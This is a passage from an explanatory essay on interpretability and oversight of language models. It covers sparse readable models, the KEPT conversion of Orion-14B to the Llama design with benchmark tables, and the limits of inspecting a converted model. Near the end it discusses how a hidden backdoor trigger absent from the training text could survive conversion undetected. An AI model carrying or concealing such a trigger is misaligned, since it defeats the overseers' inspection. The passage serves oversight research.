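A required design could also become obsolete before anyone understood it. Gao and colleagues' models are close relatives of GPT-2 and usually process 256 tokens at a time, while about a third of the models in the 2026 count accept a million tokens. If a regulator had required SoLU in 2022, the industry would have been committed to neurons that look easier to interpret than they are.

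Readable models can be useful even if they don't become the standard. Korznikov and colleagues know which neurons their sparse model uses, so they could check whether inspection tools find them. Transcoders recovered the neurons' output directions with an average similarity of 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.465 for SAEs. Someone inspecting an ordinary model doesn't know the right answers in advance, but can use this result when choosing a tool.

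### Standardising a model after training

Developers can change a model's architecture after training. In *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026) present KEPT, a method for converting a trained model to the common Llama design. They applied it to Orion-14B, which is strong in East Asian languages. A Korean leaderboard had rejected Orion-14B because it needs custom code to run.

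The two designs were already very similar. The main difference was the normalisation step, which occurs 81 times in Orion:

LayerNorm: *γ*ᵢ · (*x*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation + *β*ᵢ

RMSNorm: *θ*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ / root mean square

If the mean is zero, the standard deviation equals the root mean square. Setting *θ* to *γ* then makes the two formulas identical except for the constant *β*, which the Llama design has no parameter for. In Orion, the means were close enough to zero that almost all of the remaining error came from the missing *β*.

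The conversion starts by copying every other weight unchanged and setting *θ* = *γ*. The researchers then train the new model to reproduce the original's outputs on about 123 million tokens of general text, which took four days on one GPU. They can match either the final token scores or the residual stream after every layer. The table shows results for the chat version:

| Model | Average on six benchmarks | Conversation score (1 to 10) |
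|---|---|---|
| Original Orion | 59.06 | 7.12 |
| Weights copied, no further training | 34.24 | 1.23 |
| Copied, then trained to predict the same text | 56.15 | 5.71 |
| Copied, then trained to match token scores | 58.86 | 7.03 |
| Copied, then trained to match the residual stream | 58.14 | 6.88 |

The leaderboard accepted the converted base model, which scored more than seven points above the next-best entry of similar size. The model also kept abilities that the training text barely exercised, such as programming and conversation. But the researchers converted only this model, and changed only its normalisation and interface. They haven't demonstrated a harder conversion, such as one to grouped-query attention, and they argue that no exact formula exists for converting between two common types of feed-forward block.

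### Does the converted model reveal the original?

If an overseer converts an unusual model to the standard design and inspects the converted version with familiar tools, the findings may not apply to the original, even if the two models were trained to behave alike.

KEPT is more promising because the converted model starts from the original model's weights, much as a fine-tuned model starts from its base. A probe or circuit found in the converted model therefore has a good chance of working in the original.

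Even so, at the stage shown in the table's second row, the converted model could barely hold a conversation, although its attention and feed-forward weights were identical to the original's. Later training restored its behaviour, but not necessarily every internal step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that matching only the token scores lets the internal activations drift. Matching the residual stream keeps them closer to the original's and gave similar benchmark results, so it would be the better choice for an overseer.

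The published comparison covers only the models' outputs. The original and converted chat models had the same most likely next token at 91.4% of positions, so they would differ at about 86 places in a text of 1,000 tokens. Many of these may be near-ties, since the two models' probabilities were close overall. To find out whether the internals also match, researchers could run both models on the same text, compare their activations layer by layer, and repeat the important circuit tests on the original. The two models have the same dimensions, so researchers could compare the activations directly, without first mapping one model's onto the other's.

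Rare behaviour is the hardest case. If Orion had a hidden trigger that never appeared in the 123 million training tokens, the copied weights might preserve it, but nothing in the training would reward the converted model for keeping it. Finding the trigger in the converted model would be a strong reason to suspect the original, but failing to find it would be much weaker evidence that the original had no trigger. Yang and colleagues warn that bias and unsafe behaviour can carry over, and advise developers to repeat safety evaluations on a converted model.

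Much of this uncertainty disappears if the developer withdraws the original and serves the converted model instead, because overseers can then inspect the system that people use.

Researchers could also try to convert an existing model to a readable design. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They suggest building a sparse counterpart for a narrow topic such as deception, which would take less work than explaining a whole model. So far, they have shown only that a few simple changes carry over between small models.

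### Who proposes to require such a design?

Researchers developing sparse designs present them as tools for study, not as rules for the industry. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's project, calls the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The team accepts this downside because it makes the circuits so clean. The EU AI Act requires providers to document their architecture but lets them choose the design.

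A regulator who wanted to go further could require a measurable result instead of a particular set of layers, so that developers could change their designs as long as they still achieved the result. Requiring small circuits would be a mistake, because Drori's nonsense task shows how easily a search can produce one. It would be better to require developers to use their explanation to predict how the full model will behave on new inputs, including failures, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists. They did this for a simple task in a very small model, which is still far from explaining why a commercial model gave a particular answer.
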